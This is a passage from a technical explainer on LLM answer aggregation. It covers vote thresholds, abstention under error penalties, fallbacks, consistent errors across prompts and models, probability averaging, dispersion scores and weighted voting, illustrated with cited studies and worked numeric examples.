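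More prompts make the problem worse if the developer requires a strict majority. With 15 votes, the most frequent answer is right 69% of the time. But requiring eight of the 15 votes to agree lowers overall accuracy to 21%, because the right answer's share of the votes settles near 40% and seldom passes one half. Answered accuracy reaches 94%, but on less than a quarter of the questions, so a developer who tracked only answered accuracy would wrongly conclude that tripling the number of prompts had worked very well.

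### How much a wrong answer costs

Overall accuracy treats an abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad. Often they aren't. A simple way to express the difference is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns q − c(1 − q) points on average, which is more than zero when

q > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty, any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. If an error costs as much as a right answer earns, the cut-off is 50%, and if it costs three times as much, the cut-off is 75%. Here are the scores for the 100 invented questions:

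| Rule | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| At least 2 votes of 5 | **74** | 48 | −4 |
| At least 3 votes | 68 | **52** | 20 |
| At least 4 votes | 59 | 50 | 32 |
| At least 5 votes | 46 | 42 | **34** |

The best threshold moves from two votes to three and then to five as errors become more expensive. To find it directly, the developer can look at the questions with exactly two, three, four or five votes for the top answer:

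| Votes for the top answer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Answering pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 46 | 4 | 92% | 11.5 |

The last column is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 11.5 times the reward for a right one, even unanimous answers lose points overall, and the system should never answer.

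A threshold is too low if answers with exactly that many votes have an accuracy below the cut-off, even if the average over all answered questions is above it. At c = 3, the cut-off is 75%, and a threshold of three votes gives 81% accuracy on the answered questions. But the unanimous questions raise that average, and answers with exactly three votes are right only 56% of the time, so they lose points. The vote share shouldn't be compared with the cut-off either. Four votes of five is a share of 0.8, but answers with four votes are right only 72% of the time, so the system should withhold them at this penalty.

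Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, where t = c/(1 + c). The advantage over always abstaining is then

coverage × (answered accuracy − t)

At t = 0 this is overall accuracy again. A vote with a threshold beats a single prompt when

coverage × (answered accuracy − t) > single-prompt accuracy − t

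This is the earlier condition with a penalty for errors added. If single-prompt accuracy is below t, the right-hand side is negative, so any threshold that gives an accuracy of at least t on the answered questions beats the single prompt, however few questions the system answers. A threshold that looks useless on a benchmark can therefore be indispensable in a hospital, where errors do more harm, even if the answers are exactly the same.

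The reversal occurs on real questions with Mehta's agents. At c = 1, the plain vote over five runs scores highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, as it does at c = 0. At c = 3, requiring four of five runs to agree earns Claude 34 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for the plain vote and 26 for a single run. Llama 3.1 70B loses 6 points with a single run but gains 30 under the same rule. At this penalty, Gemini 3 Pro loses points at every threshold because even its unanimous answers are right less than 75% of the time, so it should not answer.

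### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Most benchmarks set c to zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that MMLU, GSM8K and two other widely used tests give no credit for abstaining. On a multiple-choice test scored this way, a random guess always has a higher expected score than no answer. A published comparison on such a test will therefore favour plurality voting over any threshold that makes the system abstain, even if the threshold would be useful in practice.

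*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the scoring matters for a rule much like a unanimous vote. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, with only resampling to vary the answers, and then judged whether the two were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary scoring, the rule reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so anyone choosing systems by accuracy would have rejected it.

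They then stated the scoring in the prompt, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The two-answer method now scored higher than a single answer for every model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the method no longer abstained but had the model choose the better of its two answers, so the gain in plain accuracy came from a rule that always answers, as one would expect from the condition on coverage. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check and would have scored higher by never answering.

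Other tests penalize wrong answers heavily. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that look up documents before answering. It subtracts four points for a wrong answer, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how readily they abstain by default. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead tells 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points, the largest of which raises the cut-off to 99%.

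Moon's results suggest that, at least for small models, telling the model the penalty does not make an external vote unnecessary. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a cut-off of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the stated cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the cut-off rose, though evidently not enough.

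A threshold applied outside the model can't fail in this way, because a stricter one never leads to more answers, but it can still be set wrongly. Moon also tried an external threshold on each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right, after adjusting these estimates on questions with known answers. When the adjustment used one set of trivia questions and the test used another, the external threshold did worse at a cut-off of 75% than the simple instruction to answer or abstain. A vote threshold probably carries the same risk, since answers with four votes of five may be right 72% of the time on one set of questions and 50% on another.

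### What happens to the unanswered questions

The scoring rule so far gives an abstention zero points, which fits a system that leaves the question open and does no harm by it. In many uses, though, a person or another model takes over. Let h be the probability that this fallback gets the question right, and r the cost of using it, in points. Passing the question on then earns h − c(1 − h) − r on average, and the system should give its own answer when

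q > h − r / (1 + c)

The cut-off is the accuracy of the fallback, minus an allowance for the points deducted for using it. That allowance shrinks as the penalty for errors grows. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and each review deducts 0.2 points, the cut-off is 70% with no penalty for errors and 85% with a three-point penalty. In the 100-question example, the 70% cut-off requires four of the five votes to agree, and the 85% cut-off requires all five.

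A good enough fallback removes the original conflict. This table shows the total number of right answers when the fallback is free and wrong answers carry no penalty:

| Threshold (votes of 5) | Questions passed on | No fallback | Stronger model, right on 60% of them | Person, right on 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 16 | 68 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 59 | 78.2 | 87.8 |
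| 5 | 50 | 46 | 76 | 91 |

When a person answers the questions on which the vote abstains, the strictest threshold gives the highest overall accuracy, but the person has to answer half of the questions. The result depends on h, the fallback's accuracy on the questions it receives. These are mostly the hard ones, so if the fallback is a stronger model, its average accuracy on the whole test would overestimate h.

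More attempts by the same model may be a poor fallback. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines a related procedure in which further replies replace the result of a first vote if enough of them agree. When five matching replies were enough to replace the first result, additional reasoning by the same model usually confirmed it. When the first vote was wrong, the new replies most often did not agree on any answer. Requiring more agreement made replacements rarer but didn't consistently make them more likely to correct an error.

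Passing questions to different models can work better. In *LLMs as a Jury*, two models answer every question, and the system calls two more only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the first pair alone was right 92.0% of the time. Calling the others on the 11% of problems where the pair disagreed raised this to 95.6%, at an average of 2.2 calls per problem. On graduate-level science questions, the pair disagreed 70% of the time, so the system made 3.4 calls on average and saved little compared with always using all four. The system was as accurate as the full panel on every test, partly because when the first two models agree, the other two can tie with them but can't outvote them.

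Even after a second attempt at the questions it abstained on, a system can answer fewer questions correctly than if it had answered every question once. Varshney and Baral (2023) illustrate this in *Post-Abstention* with a model that is right 70% of the time. Abstention raises its accuracy on answered questions to 85% at 71% coverage, and a second attempt raises coverage to 80% with little loss of accuracy. Even at 85% accuracy, that is only 68% of all questions answered correctly, compared with the original 70%. A second attempt also has to give better results than lowering the threshold, which takes less computation. In one of their experiments, with a tiny model from before the current generation, a second model re-examined the leading candidate answers and coverage rose from 70% to 81%. The error rate among answered questions was 24.8%, compared with 25.8% when the threshold was lowered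 to reach the same coverage.

They also considered showing a person two to five candidate answers for each question the system abstained on, and counted the person as right whenever the list contained the right answer. This assumes that people always recognise the right answer. Real reviewers would do worse, especially on questions that produced several plausible answers, so a developer should measure h with them before relying on it.

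If nobody else answers the questions the system abstains on, it also matters who asked them. Mehta warns that an agreement-based rule may abstain more often on rare types of question or on questions in minority languages. At 80% coverage, the system could then answer nearly all questions from most users and very few from some, and the average score would not show this difference.

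## Errors that are the same under every prompt

An error that is the same under every prompt passes any agreement threshold, so it never reaches the fallback, which only receives questions on which the vote abstains. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Hallucinations* from a medical test question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The related model Llama-3-8B made the same mistake but switched to other answers when the order changed, so a threshold could catch its error.

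The vote share measures how often a model repeats an answer, whether or not the answer is true. It can warn of errors only because models tend to repeat right answers more often than wrong ones. This tendency fails when a model has learned something false, or when it has not learned the relevant fact and one guess looks much more plausible than the rest.

The newest models make such errors too. The results of Song and colleagues imply that GPT-6.1-sol gave the same wrong answer in all eight orders on about 17% of questions, nearly as many as the 19% on which its answers differed. Mehta's agents were consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of their questions.

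### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that produce about the same accuracy on a benchmark but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models from six families on eight benchmarks of factual questions. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled or redrew the worked examples, or paraphrased the text to make 10 to 50 variants of each question. They counted the option with the best probability score as the model's answer, so random decoding did not affect the results.

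They define two measures:

- ambiguity = the fraction of questions on which at least two variants give different answers
- self-consistency = the pairwise agreement between the variants of one question

A question counts as "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, which with 20 orders requires at least 18 matching answers. A prompt-agnostic error is a wrong answer that passes this test. Ganesh and colleagues label every answer that fails it "randomness", including right answers, because another prompt could easily have produced a wrong one.

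Accuracy barely changed between prompts. On Med-HALT, a set of medical examination questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy over 20 orders of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. (The paper's text gives 0.23, but its tables list that figure for a different model.) Yet the model changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31.0%.

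These figures also limit how well a unanimous vote can do. If a model gets a question right under every variant, that question counts in full towards its average accuracy. The share of such questions therefore can't exceed the accuracy, and a unanimous vote has an answered accuracy of at most

accuracy / (1 − ambiguity)

The last two columns below follow from this limit.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Highest possible accuracy of unanimous answers | Questions always answered wrongly, at least |
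|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | 88% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 22.9% | 26% | 57% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. For example, when asked who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently answered Rosa Parks, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent in this way. Answers on Med-HALT were much more random, which suggests that the models were often guessing. An agreement threshold would therefore catch many more errors on Med-HALT, even where accuracy on the two datasets is similar.

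Part of this contrast may come from how the prompts were varied. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, but on TruthfulQA they shuffled only six worked examples placed before the question, which may affect a model less. Some of the errors also come from flaws in the benchmark. One of their four examples of a consistent error on Med-HALT is a question about an image that the dataset doesn't include. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-J to Llama 3, and have at most 30 billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to current models.

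Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether error-detection scores track an answer's correctness or its consistency across prompts. They used four scores, including the spread of a model's probabilities over the options and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They did the same for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. Over four scores and three benchmarks, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 11 of 12 tests for consistency but only 6 of 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, no score differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

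So the scores seem to track consistency better than correctness, but the evidence is fairly weak. The test compares averages across 16 models, several of them closely related, and doesn't show how well a score would sort one model's individual answers. A small p-value also doesn't mean the difference is large.

### A higher threshold can lower answered accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. On 10 of them the model always gives the wrong answer. On the other 90 it gives the right answer with probability 0.6 per vote. With five independent votes, the expected results are:

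| Threshold (votes of 5) | Right | Wrong, among the 90 | Wrong, among the 10 | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 10 | 61% |
| 4 | 30.3 | 7.8 | 10 | 63% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 10 | 39% |

Requiring four matching votes instead of three helps slightly. Requiring five instead of four removes about 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 77% of the discarded answers were right. When all votes must agree, the 10 consistent errors outnumber all the other answers combined.

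Taking more votes makes this problem worse. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on answered questions falls from 63% with five votes (four must match) to 44% with 15 votes (12 must match). An answer with a probability of 0.6 rarely gets 80% of 15 votes by chance, while a consistent error always gets all of them.

The reversal depends on the test having few questions that the model finds easy. If the test also contained 50 questions that the model always gets right, the three accuracies would be 74%, 82% and 84%, and the curve would rise despite the same 10 errors. This is probably why most published curves keep rising, although some fall, as BioMistral-7B's did on medical questions. A developer can spot the problem by measuring the accuracy of the unanimous answers separately.

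### Confident errors and uncertainty scores

Larger models may make fewer errors that disagreement can reveal. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's deterministic answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and called a wrong answer consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

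They also tested how well several scores distinguish such errors from right answers. One was semantic entropy, which groups resampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. A randomly chosen inconsistent error had a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer 82–92% of the time. For consistent errors the figure was 36–54%, about chance or worse. This follows from the definition, because sixteen answers with the same meaning have no spread, so no right answer can score lower than a consistent error.

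The other scores also got worse, and they are more informative because they don't count repeated answers. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether its own answers to science questions were true, it scored 76% for inconsistent errors and 63% for consistent ones. A probe, a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal state, scored 92% for inconsistent errors and 79% for consistent ones. Consistent errors thus partly resemble knowledge even in the model's internal state.

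*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how these errors limit a system that abstains based on entropy. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate among answered questions below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding a probe that predicts correctness made lower error rates possible. With Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers to trivia questions had an entropy of zero, but the probe still gave them different scores. On its own, the probe ranked answers better than entropy did for Qwen3-4B but worse for Llama-3.2-3B. The probe also needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

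Paraphrasing reaches some errors that resampling misses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether any equivalent prompt recovers the right answer. They tried 30 paraphrases of each question with different instructions and decoding settings. If some combination worked, they called the error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". (Other authors use the word almost the opposite way. In *DECK* (2026), "confabulation" means an unsure error that changes from sample to sample, and "entrenched" means the same confident error every time.)

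Methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions. But majority voting often can't fix an error even when some paraphrase can. On the median question of this type, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. With so few votes, the right answer wins only if the votes for wrong answers are split widely. Usually the best realistic outcome is that they are split enough for the system to abstain.

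### Voters from different models

If one model repeats its mistakes, a natural remedy is to poll others. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which come from four developers. Each answered every question once, so only the model varied. The table shows the questions on which all four agreed:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
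|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The last column shows the "shared-error floor", the errors that no threshold on this panel can remove. When coverage is low, even a small floor can make up a large share of the answers given. On GPQA, these errors occur on 3% of all questions but account for 23% of the answers given.

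The paper derives the floor from three properties of a panel. Let a be the average accuracy of its M models, ρ the correlation between the errors of two models, and s the probability that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The product of the factors in square brackets is the probability that all M models are wrong. If they are, s^M is the probability that they all choose the same wrong answer.

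For four models that are each right 70% of the time, with s = 0.7, the floor would be 0.2% if their errors were independent. Across five benchmarks, the measured correlation averaged 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for resampled answers from one model, which give floors of 2.7% and 4.4%. In this example, using different models lowers the floor considerably but leaves it far above the level for independent errors. The real advantage of mixing models is probably larger, because one model's wrong answers are also more likely to be identical, which raises s for the resampled answers.

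The formula predicts that the floor shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, because s^M does. This is too optimistic for questions on which nearly every model shares a misconception. On those questions s is close to 1, and adding models only adds votes for the wrong answer. A single value of s also fits MMLU-Pro badly, predicting a floor of 41% when the measured floor is 14.3%. Allowing for several common wrong answers lowers the prediction to 15.5%.

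The apparent error floor on GPQA comes from only six answers graded wrong out of 26 unanimous ones. According to the paper's own case study, the panel was right on two of the six but the grader failed to recognise the answer. Counting those two as correct would raise answered accuracy to 85%. In a third, the panel's 1,900 kJ/mol and the official 11.44 kJ/g are the same quantity in different units. The panel's plain vote also scored only 36.9% on GPQA, the same as the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B in Bahuguna's resampling experiment. Strict grading of free-text answers may therefore explain part of the floor on GPQA, and perhaps on MMLU-Pro.

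Faulty grading doesn't explain shared errors in every case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, where errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong official answer, but removing them changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%.

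Other studies disagree on how many errors models share. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Because the overlap was small, they trained a probe on a second model's internal state while it read the first model's answer. Adding this second probe raised the ranking figure from 79% to 87% for consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

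*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That is much less encouraging than the 9.6%, but the two figures count different things. The 87% covers only models that got the question wrong, while the 9.6% also counts every question that the larger Llama model knew. Free-text answers also leave more room for different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with four options, two wrong models would agree a third of the time by chance. It found agreement well above that, with more agreement between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Panels of better models may therefore share more of their remaining errors.

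On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. So at least one model was right on most of the questions the vote got wrong, and giving the better models more weight could correct some of those errors. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, weighted the votes of nine small models. A plain vote scored 63.0% and the best single model 75.0%. Weighting each model by its reliability, estimated from how the models agreed with one another and without using any correct answers, raised the vote's score to 72.3%. The score rose to 76.9% when the weighting also used the spread of each model's resampled answers. But if all the models give the same wrong answer, no set of weights can change the result.

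### Looking things up

External evidence doesn't depend on what the models have learned. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) finds that uncertainty scores are poor at detecting errors that come from false knowledge, and recommends comparing the answer with external evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy tends to be lower for wrong citations than for correct ones, so checking citations requires a lookup.

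Retrieval gives the model relevant documents along with the question. Ganesh and colleagues tried it on two benchmarks, running a separate Wikipedia search for each of ten paraphrases. The model was consistently right on more questions, and many of the remaining consistent errors became random because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. Without retrieval, for example, the model nearly always said that one man retired in 1992. With retrieval, only some paraphrases brought up the document with the correct year, 1989, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

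Ganesh and colleagues treat this as a new source of inconsistency, but it partly helps a system that can abstain, because a threshold can catch a split vote. The drawback is that votes also split when the answer is right. In another of their examples, self-consistency on a correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.49. The system also benefits only if it searches separately for each variant. If the developer searches once and then only reorders the options, every vote relies on the same documents, and a misleading document can produce a new consistent error.

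Systems that search only when the model seems unsure can also miss confident errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes such a system and acknowledges that a firmly held misconception produces low entropy, so the system skips the search. Majority voting has the same weakness if only the abstentions go to a person or a stronger model. To find consistent errors, someone has to check a sample of the unanimous answers as well. The errors may still be hard to correct, since Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were the hardest type to fix, even with external knowledge.

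### Votes over permuted batches

A vote can only cancel influences that differ between the variants. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the common money-saving practice of grading many items in one prompt. They had open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 short student answers, in random batches of 25. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions.

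A human marked one student's answer correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when it graded the answer alone, but marked it only partly correct in one batch. It gave that same grade to the answer in the batch after the researchers renamed the item labels and again after they reworded the instruction, each time with a probability of 1.00. A vote over those three variants would have unanimously chosen the wrong grade.

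Xie and Alanwar then graded each batch in nine different orders and took a majority vote for every item. After voting, 52–60% of the original changes in decisions between two sets of random batches remained. Shuffling a batch changes each item's position and the order of its 24 neighbours, but the neighbours stay the same.

The remainder is large even though the choice of neighbours accounted for only about 17% of the variation that batches caused in the models' underlying scores, because the number of changed decisions is roughly proportional to the square root of that variation. Averaging over nine orders leaves 0.17 + 0.83/9 ≈ 0.26 of the variation, and therefore about √0.26 ≈ 0.51 of the changed decisions. A majority vote does a little worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the cut-off, which fits the overall figure of 56%.

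Voting over different batches varies the neighbours, but the majority over 15 random batches still differed from the decision on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. When the two differed, the majority was not always wrong. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, it matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items, and in one combination on 83%.

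## Other ways to use the same answers

A majority vote doesn't account for how strongly the model preferred each option, and the winner's vote share doesn't show whether the other votes went to one option or several. A developer who has already paid for the replies can use this information at little or no extra cost.

### Averaging probabilities over the orders

Some models report a probability for every option. The developer can map these probabilities back to the original options and average them. If pᵢ(j) is the probability of option j under order i, then over n orders

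mean probability of j = (p₁(j) + p₂(j) + … + pₙ(j)) / n

The system picks the option with the highest mean, and that mean replaces the vote share when the system decides whether to answer. Another version averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which picks the same winner as multiplying them. Here are two invented questions with three orders each:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean | Product |
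|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: Canberra | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Question 1: Sydney | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.182 |
| Question 2: Canberra | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| Question 2: Sydney | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.0099 |

Canberra wins the vote 2–1 on both questions. On the first, the mean favours Sydney, because the model strongly prefers Sydney under one order and only weakly prefers Canberra under the other two. On the second, Canberra wins on the mean but loses on the product, because the model gives it a probability near zero under one order. Canberra is the right answer, so the mean and the product can both do worse than the vote when the model is confidently wrong under one order.

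On the two Qwen3 models that Khan and colleagues compressed to 4 bits, averaging logarithms was at most 0.5 points more accurate than voting, well within the margin of error. It also made the final answers somewhat steadier. When they repeated the procedure with four other orders, the smaller model's final answer changed on 32.7% of questions with voting, 31.0% with mean probabilities and 27.1% with mean logarithms. Their vote already used the mean probability to break ties, so these figures may slightly overstate how well voting alone performs.

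Averaging improved the confidence figures much more. At full precision and under a single order, Qwen3-1.7B gave its chosen option an average probability of 91% but was right only 67% of the time. After averaging over four orders, these figures were 80% and 71%. But the averaged probability was only slightly better than the number of agreeing orders at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For the smaller model, it did so 72% of the time, compared with about 70% for the number of agreeing orders. For the larger model, both scores did so about 80% of the time. The practical advantage of averaging is finer control, because a threshold on the mean can be set almost anywhere.

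### Two splits with the same vote share

Even when a model returns only its answers, the developer can look at how the losing votes are spread. Five replies can split 3–2 or 3–1–1, and the top answer's vote share is 0.6 either way. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares the vote share with two other scores. Let p₁ be the share of the most frequent answer, p₂ the share of the next, and m the number of different answers.

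- first-second distance = p₁ − p₂
- entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)
- entropy score = 1 − H / ln m

Entropy rises with disagreement, so the entropy score turns it round to give more consistent replies a higher score. (For unanimous replies the formula divides zero by zero, and the program has to set the score to 1.)

| Split | Vote share | First-second distance | Entropy | Entropy score |
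|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The first-second distance is higher for 3–1–1, where the leader is two votes ahead, than for 3–2, where the lead is one vote. Moving one of the leader's votes to a rival would reverse the 3–2 result but at worst tie the 3–1–1 result.

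Entropy can rank the two splits either way. Plain entropy is lower for 3–2, which makes it look safer, and pairwise agreement also favours 3–2. Dividing the entropy by ln m reverses the order, but oddly it also makes 3–2 look slightly less safe than 2–1–1–1, where the model gave four different answers.

The two scores give opposite rankings even on the example that Lyu and colleagues use to introduce them. In one distribution over ten answers, the leader has 50% and the runner-up 49%. In the other, the leader also has 50%, but the other nine answers share the rest equally. The first-second distance is 0.01 for the near-tie and 0.44 for the other distribution. By their formula, the entropy score is about 0.67 for the near-tie and 0.22 for the other, so the near-tie ranks as far more trustworthy. When only two answers are possible, all these scores rank questions in the same order as the vote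 share, so changing the score doesn't help.

Lyu and colleagues tested the scores on 11 models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 resampled answers to each prompt. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The last column shows the best method that did not rely on agreement between samples, such as asking the model how sure it was.

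| Model | Vote share | First-second distance | Entropy score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |

The vote share had the best Brier score for seven of the 11 models, and each of the other two scores was best for two. The differences among the three were small compared with the advantage they all had over the other methods.

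These results don't settle which score to use with a threshold, because a threshold depends only on how a score ranks the questions, while the Brier score also depends on its scale. A 3–2 split gets 0.6, 0.2 or 0.03 depending on the formula, and the Brier score is calculated as if each number were a probability of being right. A developer can correct for the scale by setting the threshold on questions with known answers. The models are also old, and the study did not permute the prompts. The vote share still seems a sensible default for most systems, and the first-second distance is worth trying when there are many possible answers.

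### Votes with different weights

A weighted vote gives each reply i a weight wᵢ that reflects its apparent quality:

total for answer a = sum of wᵢ over the replies that give a

If three replies are Sydney, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and two are Canberra, with weights 0.8 and 0.9, Sydney wins the plain vote 3–2 but Canberra wins the weighted vote 1.7 to 1.2. The weights can come from the model's word probabilities, which requires access to those probabilities, or from asking the model to rate its own reply, which usually takes another call.

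Weighting can correct a vote only if right replies tend to get higher weights than wrong replies to the same question. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that common weights often fail to do this on hard problems. One of them, self-certainty, measures how concentrated the model's word probabilities are. On olympiad-level science problems, it ranked a right reply above a wrong one only 57% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B and 32% of the time for Ministral3-14B, so weighting Ministral3-14B's replies by self-certainty would favour the wrong ones.

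The paper's own weight, prefix consistency, depends on whether a line of reasoning leads to the same answer twice. The system cuts each reply after 75% of its text and has the model write a new ending. If the answer stays the same, it gets a weight of 1. If it changes, the old and new answers each get a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the strictest version. Suppose three replies give Sydney, but their new endings give Canberra, Perth and Melbourne, while two other replies give Canberra both times. Canberra then gets 2⅛ votes and Sydney gets ⅜.

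With two possible answers, the condition for success is easy to derive. Let π be the probability that a reply is right, r_C the probability that a right answer comes back, and r_W the probability that a wrong one does. When the answer changes, both answers get the same weight and cancel out. Only repeated answers matter, so with enough replies the right answer wins if

π·r_C > (1 − π)·r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

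A plain vote needs π above 50%. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones, which would lower the requirement to about 25%. That figure is probably too low for the hardest problems, because the model repeated right answers less often on problems it rarely solved.

Right answers came back more often than wrong ones for all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, though only by 45.0% to 37.5% for Nemotron2-9B on the science problems. In 15 of the 20, prefix consistency separated right replies from wrong ones better than any other tested weight. To get 99% of the improvement that plain voting eventually achieves, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), counting the new endings.

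Measuring the saving at 99% of the improvement makes it look larger, because plain voting approaches its final accuracy very slowly. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the weighted vote needed about a twentieth as many tokens as plain voting to get 99% of the improvement, but about two thirds as many to get 75% of it. For Nemotron3-30B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where a single reply was already right 90% of the time, the weighted vote needed more tokens than plain voting.

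The method doesn't need word probabilities, but the developer must be able to see the reasoning and make the model continue from a chosen point. Iwase and colleagues used resampling and always returned an answer, so they didn't test whether the weighted totals give a better threshold for abstaining.

### A fitted inconsistency score

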